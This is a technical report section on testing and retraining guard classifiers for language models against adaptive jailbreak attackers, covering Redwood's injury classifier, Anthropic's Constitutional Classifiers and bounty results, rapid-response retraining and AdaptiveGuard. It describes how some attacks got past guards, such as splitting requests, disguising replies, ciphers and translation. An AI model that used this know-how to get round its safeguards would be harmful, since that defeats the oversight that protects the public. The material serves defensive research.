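The acceptable false-positive rate also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* recommends a very low rate for bank alerts and one-time passwords, since blocking one can lock a customer out of an account. For channels full of advertising, it suggests combining up to seven classifiers and flagging a message if any of them does. In its tests, combining all seven this way missed 0.21% of unaltered spam but flagged 11.4% of harmless messages.

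The spam study didn't compare BERT before and after adversarial training at the same false-positive rate, so some of the retrained model's advantage on altered spam could come from flagging messages more readily. Raising its threshold until it flagged no more harmless messages than the original model would show how much of the advantage remains. Most of the gain on look-alike letters would probably remain, but the gains of two or three points on other attacks might not.

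Sometimes no threshold meets the false-alarm limit while keeping accuracy high enough. Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 for each of their detectors, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the public security-related prompts. With F1 at that level, the lowest rate DeBERTa-v3 could reach was 22.6% on average. In one run, it confidently misclassified 32% of all the difficult harmless prompts, giving them scores of at least 0.9. A threshold high enough to pass those prompts would also let many attacks through, so a developer in this position needs better training data or a different model.

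## Testing against attackers who adapt, and retraining after deployment

A held-out test uses attacks that the developers chose in advance, but someone attacking a deployed classifier can see which messages get through and revise the ones that don't. A classifier can therefore do well on a held-out test and fail soon after release. Qwen3Guard did well on HarmBench, for example, but the attacker in *DARWIN* got past it in fewer than three queries on average.

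### Why fixed tests overstate robustness

A fixed test gives each attack one try. If every try had the same independent chance $p$ of success, an attacker with $q$ tries would succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^q$$

With $p = 0.01$, the classifier would stop 99% of attacks in a fixed test. An attacker with 100 tries would get through at least once 63% of the time, and one with 500 tries more than 99% of the time.

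An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so real attempts aren't independent, and later ones tend to be better than earlier ones. But some harmful requests may be so hard to disguise that no number of attempts will get them past the classifier. The only way to find out whether repeated attempts will succeed is to let an attacker work on the finished classifier.

Adaptive attacks have broken most of the published defences they were tested on. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that defences with near-zero reported attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break.

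### Queries, hours and money per success

For an automated attacker, the natural measure is the share of messages on which it succeeds within a query budget. If $q_i$ is the number of queries needed for message $i$, and $n$ is the number of messages the classifier got right before the attack, then

$$\text{ASR}(q) = \frac{\text{number of messages with } q_i \leq q}{n}$$

Reporting ASR at a single budget can mislead because success rates measured with different budgets aren't comparable. *DARWIN*'s attacker had 20 attempts per prompt, for example, while He and colleagues allowed about 250 per task when they tested AI agents. Plotting ASR against $q$ avoids this problem and also shows whether more training has made attacks harder or only delayed them. This distinction matters because Howe and colleagues found that the attacker's compute grew more slowly than the developer's.

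People are slow but inventive, so the usual measure for human attackers is time or money per success. The total should include time spent on failed attacks. If ten people each work for eight hours and find four ways past the guard, the result is 20 hours per success, even if each successful attack took only two hours to write. Ten wordings of the same trick should count as one success, and an attack that no longer contains a harmful request should not count at all.

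Finding no successful attacks in $H$ hours of testing suggests the true rate is probably below three per $H$ hours, assuming successes arrive at a constant rate. This rough limit applies only to attackers with skills, tools and incentives similar to the testers'.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which researchers judged a classifier by how long people needed to fool it. The classifier read three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and decided whether the fourth described an injury to a character. It filtered the output of a story-writing model, much as a guard filters a chat assistant's replies.

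They started with DeBERTa-v3-large, a model with 304 million parameters, and 166,210 labelled story excerpts. Then they attacked the classifier in three rounds, retraining it after each:

1. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier scored as less than 5% likely to be injuries. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' successes, and the researchers kept only paraphrases that also fooled the classifier. This added 12,514 examples.
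3. Contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This added 4,904 examples.

People labelled all the examples, including the paraphrases. For a fair comparison, the researchers removed one ordinary excerpt for each adversarial one they added, so every version trained on the same amount of data. Adversarial examples made up about 11% of the final training set.

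| | Minutes per failure, before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Contractors without the tool | 20 | 44 |

The classifier's performance on ordinary excerpts didn't change. The original and final versions both missed two of 2,447 injuries, and both rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. That rejection rate is acceptable for a story generator, which can write another sentence, but a guard that blocked a quarter of harmless messages would be useless.

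Doubling the attackers' time is a modest gain, because someone who needs 26 minutes per failure can still find about 18 in an eight-hour day. The time per failure also depends on the attacker. The contractors' later successes were mostly borderline cases, such as a death that the text only implied. When the researchers used the tool with different tactics, they found more blatant failures involving direct injuries.

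Adversarial training doesn't seem to have created many new weaknesses, since the attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used the same kind of test on a much larger scale. They worked at Anthropic and built guard classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Almost all of the harmful training data was synthetic:

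1. Write a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless topics. For chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals is a harmful topic and high-school chemistry a harmless one.
2. Have a model with no training to refuse harmful requests write messages on every topic, along with harmful and harmless replies. Discard any accidental refusals.
3. Translate and paraphrase the results, and apply known jailbreak techniques to them, both singly and in combination.
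4. Train one classifier on users' messages and another on the model's replies, adding a pool of ordinary harmless text to both.

The reply classifier gives a new score after each token, so it can stop a harmful reply partway through. In this report's terms, the method is closer to static augmentation than to adversarial training, because most of the attacks came from a list of techniques rather than a search against the current classifier. Its advantage is that it covers a wide range of attack strategies. When developers notice a gap, they can add a rule or technique and generate new data.

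Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding faults. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. They knew how the system was built and tried to get answers to ten harmful questions, for up to $15,000 per report.

Sharma and colleagues tested for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a subject. They chose this target because making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without expertise would need reliable help with most of them. For each question, language models wrote a checklist of the information an unguarded model's answer would contain. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. A universal jailbreak had to succeed on all ten questions.

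None of the 113 reports did. Nine succeeded on more than six questions, but when answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five. Many of the best reports exploited the grading. Some rephrased a question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that happened to match items on the checklist.

This was strong evidence, but the early version it came from was undeployable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. A later version, limited to chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. It blocked over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude alone. But these were automated tests on stored attacks, so the paper never showed that one system could both refuse little traffic and resist human attackers. Anthropic's *Next-generation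 Constitutional Classifiers* later acknowledged that a bug bounty participant had found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

### The second version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two types of attack that got past the original design. One splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, for example across a computer program, and has the model reassemble them. The other has the model disguise its reply, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The reply classifier couldn't recognise the disguise because its input didn't include the message that set it up.

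One solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the message that prompted it. It was more robust but took 50% more computation. A second classifier that needed less computation was then added to screen exchanges first, so that the exchange classifier had to check only the suspicious ones.

The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a single layer that reads the activations Claude produces while writing. Those activations already exist, so the probe needs almost no extra computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

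$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −1, the combined score is 0.65. Training averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so one odd word in a harmless reply doesn't trigger a block.

Paid attackers tested each design with eight questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of them, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. A universal jailbreak had to succeed on all eight.

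| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks | Traffic refused | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

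Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk attack. Its author took 30 hours, but the effort per high-risk attack is the full 1,736 hours, because that includes the time of everyone who failed. No one found a universal jailbreak, so by the rule of three, attackers like these would probably need an average of at least 580 hours to find one.

The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the designs with confidence. If the final system were as vulnerable as the rebuilt original, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the payment rules and four of the questions before testing the last two designs.

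A result of zero also depends on the attackers. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks against the two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final system might have similar weaknesses that the paid attackers didn't find.

### Separating training data from architecture

The headline false-alarm result is a drop in refused traffic from 0.38% to 0.05%, or from 3,800 to 500 refusals per million conversations. But the rebuilt original design already refused only 0.073%, so about 93% of the drop came before any change in architecture.

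Cunningham and colleagues don't say what caused that earlier fall. The thresholds, training data, underlying models and traffic may all have differed. The 0.38% also comes from about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could easily have been 0.2 or 0.5 points.

The exchange classifier gives better evidence about architecture. Cunningham and colleagues used the existing message classifier as the exchange classifier without new training, and set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The lower rate of vulnerabilities therefore can't come from new training data or a looser threshold. Part of the reduction could come from model size, since the original reply classifier was smaller. The two systems also guarded different versions of Claude, though the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

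The probe's contribution also comes mostly from its architecture. It trained on about a quarter of the data used for the separate classifiers, and more data didn't help. On roughly 7,000 stored attack conversations, the probe and a classifier together missed fewer attacks than either did alone. Their scores were less closely related than those of two separate classifiers, which suggests that the activations contain different information than the text does.

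Evidence for the value of training data comes mainly from Sharma and colleagues, who changed the data while keeping the false-positive rate fixed:

- **Harmless topics.** Adding synthetic data on harmless topics improved detection of attacks by more than 40%. With clearer examples of what to allow, the classifier could catch more attacks for the same number of false alarms.
- **More data and more rewriting methods.** Both generally improved detection.
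- **Poor attacks.** Low-quality automated attacks could make the classifier worse. For the chemical-weapons version, the researchers left out all the automatically generated attack data because its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the harmful ones.

Better data didn't remove false alarms on specialist subjects. The chemical-weapons classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. An assistant with a low refusal rate across all traffic could still frustrate professional chemists.

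### Multiplying a few observed attacks

Even a well-tested guard will eventually miss something, so developers also need a way to repair it quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied how much a guard can learn from a few successful attacks. Their method has four steps:

1. Find a successful attack by reviewing conversations afterwards.
2. Have a language model summarise the strategy and apply it to other harmful requests. The researchers made 1,000 attempts per strategy with Llama-3.1-70B.
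3. Train the guard on the new attacks together with harmless messages.
4. Reset the threshold so that the guard flags no more harmless messages than before.

They tested this on Llama Guard 2 with six jailbreak strategies. Some used role-play or long conversations, and others hid the request in a cipher. With one observed example of each strategy, attack success fell by a factor of more than 240 on new requests using the same strategies. It fell by a factor of more than 15 on variants the guard hadn't seen, such as requests in Morse code when the training attacks used other codes.

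Most of the benefit came from adding new example attacks. Averaged over both tests, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the guard trained only on repeated copies of the observed attacks, and about 1.3% of the time when it trained on the full set of new attacks. The number of new attacks mattered more than the strength of the model that wrote them.

Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, so their test isn't fully adaptive. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew the method might exploit it. The false-alarm results may also be too favourable, because the harmless messages used for training and testing both came from WildChat.

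Repairing the guard after an attack only limits harm that builds up over many messages. It is too late if one successful answer is enough to cause serious damage.

### AdaptiveGuard

Someone has to notice a new attack before a model can be retrained to resist it. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to automate detection for a customer-service assistant run by Transurban, a toll-road company. Their guard is a 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that flags messages unlike its training data.

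The guard turns each message into an embedding $f(x)$ and measures how far this lies from the average embedding $\mu_c$ of each class, safe or unsafe:

$$d_c(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much ordinary messages vary in each direction, and a shift counts for more in directions where they vary little. If the standard deviation is 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a shift of 1 is a distance of 0.5 in the first and 2 in the second. A message far from both averages counts as unfamiliar and triggers an update.

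The guard recognised 95.5% of the jailbreaks in the test as unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues gave the guard one jailbreak at a time and tested it on 50 others of the same type after each update. The updates used LoRA, which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Across ten types of attack, the guard took a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate, and 38 for the slowest type. The larger Llama Guard models took a median of four updates.

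Two updates is very fast, but several of the attacks put different requests into the same template. A guard could learn to recognise the template from one or two copies, so this result is weak evidence of how quickly it would learn a less repetitive attack. Requests encoded in Base64 or translated into Zulu took longer to learn.

After the updates, AdaptiveGuard's median F1 score on ordinary prompts was 85%, compared with 80% for the best Llama Guard model. However, 640 of the 954 test prompts were unsafe, so a guard that flagged every prompt would score 80% if F1 treats unsafe prompts as the class to detect. When Yang and colleagues retrained all of GPT-2's parameters instead of using LoRA, it caught every jailbreak and scored 80% on ordinary prompts for every type of attack, as would be expected if it had learned to flag everything.

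The updates contained only harmful messages, which makes this kind of failure more likely, as it did in *DARWIN*'s tests. A real customer might write in Zulu, so each update should also include checked harmless messages in the same unusual format.

### Forgetting older attacks

Updating a guard for new attacks can make it worse at detecting old ones, a risk that *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) calls catastrophic forgetting.

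To measure forgetting, let $R_{t,j}$ be the share of attacks from family $j$ that the classifier catches after update $t$. After $T$ updates, it has forgotten

$$F_j = \max_{t \leq T} R_{t,j} - R_{T,j}$$

Suppose a guard catches 96% of role-play attacks just after training on them, but 81% after three more updates on other attacks. That drop is 15 percentage points of forgetting, even if the guard caught nearly all attacks of each new type right after training on it.

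AdaptiveGuard's experiments can't show whether a guard remembers old attacks after it learns new ones, though Yang and colleagues conclude that it does. In one experiment, they updated a single guard on all ten types of attack in turn, and it reached 100% on every type. However, they tested each type only after its own update and never retested the earlier types at the end. Their other experiments restarted from the original guard for each attack, so those can't show it either.

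The simplest protection is to mix old attacks into the training data for each update. The developer can also rerun old attackers against each new version, since stored attack samples are too easy a test.

Ordinary traffic changes too. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tracks both jailbreaks and harmless requests by date, and proposes retraining detectors on their own labels to avoid paying people for new ones. But a detector trained this way can reinforce its own mistakes, so people should still check a sample of its labels.

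Some companies already retrain guards this way. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a deployed guard with 1.7 billion parameters that went through six rounds of updates. Each round began when the system confirmed a new jailbreak or a harmful topic that the guard didn't cover. The current guard also helped filter its own training data, so each round focused on the weaknesses it still had.

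### A rule for releasing new versions

A retrained classifier should replace the old one only if it still catches old attacks and stays within its false-alarm budget. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, the summary of an October 2026 conference talk, gives this rule for a guard that AI agents attack continuously. It can be written as two conditions:

$$R_{\text{new},j} \geq R_{\text{old},j} - m \;\text{ for every attack family } j, \qquad \text{FPR}_{\text{new}} \leq B$$

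Here $B$ is the largest acceptable false-positive rate, and $m$ is a small margin, perhaps two points, that allows for chance. A developer could apply the rule as follows:

1. Set the new version's threshold to fit the false-alarm budget, and confirm it on separate harmless messages.
2. At that threshold, test the new version on stored attacks from every family, and rerun the attackers that produced them.
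3. Check that it catches the new attack that prompted the update, including variants left out of training.
4. Give people or an automated attacker a fixed budget to break it, and compare the cost per success with the old version's.

Checking each family separately matters because an average can hide a serious failure. If recall on one of ten families falls from 95% to 60% and the others stay the same, the average falls by only 3.5 points. Sharma and colleagues recommend these tests because a new version may look better overall but be much weaker against one type of jailbreak.

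Each family also needs enough test messages. A guard that catches 94% of an attack's messages still has about a 5% chance of catching all 50 in a test the size of AdaptiveGuard's. A few hundred messages per family would give a more reliable estimate of the catch rate.

The same rule works for the bank assistant, with accuracy on each intent in place of the false-positive rate. An update that helps the assistant recognise misspelled top-up queries could make it worse at recognising reports of stolen cards while barely changing its overall accuracy.

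The last tests should use the whole deployed system, because a good classifier can't compensate for faulty software around it. In Anthropic's first bounty programme, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, which made one report seem to contain a universal jailbreak.

If a new version fails, the developer can keep the old one running and block the new attack with a temporary text filter. Peng and colleagues had a language model write such filters from one example of each attack strategy, and the filters cut the success rate of those strategies by a factor of more than 15. They were much weaker against variants of the strategies, so they can only serve as a stopgap during another round of training.
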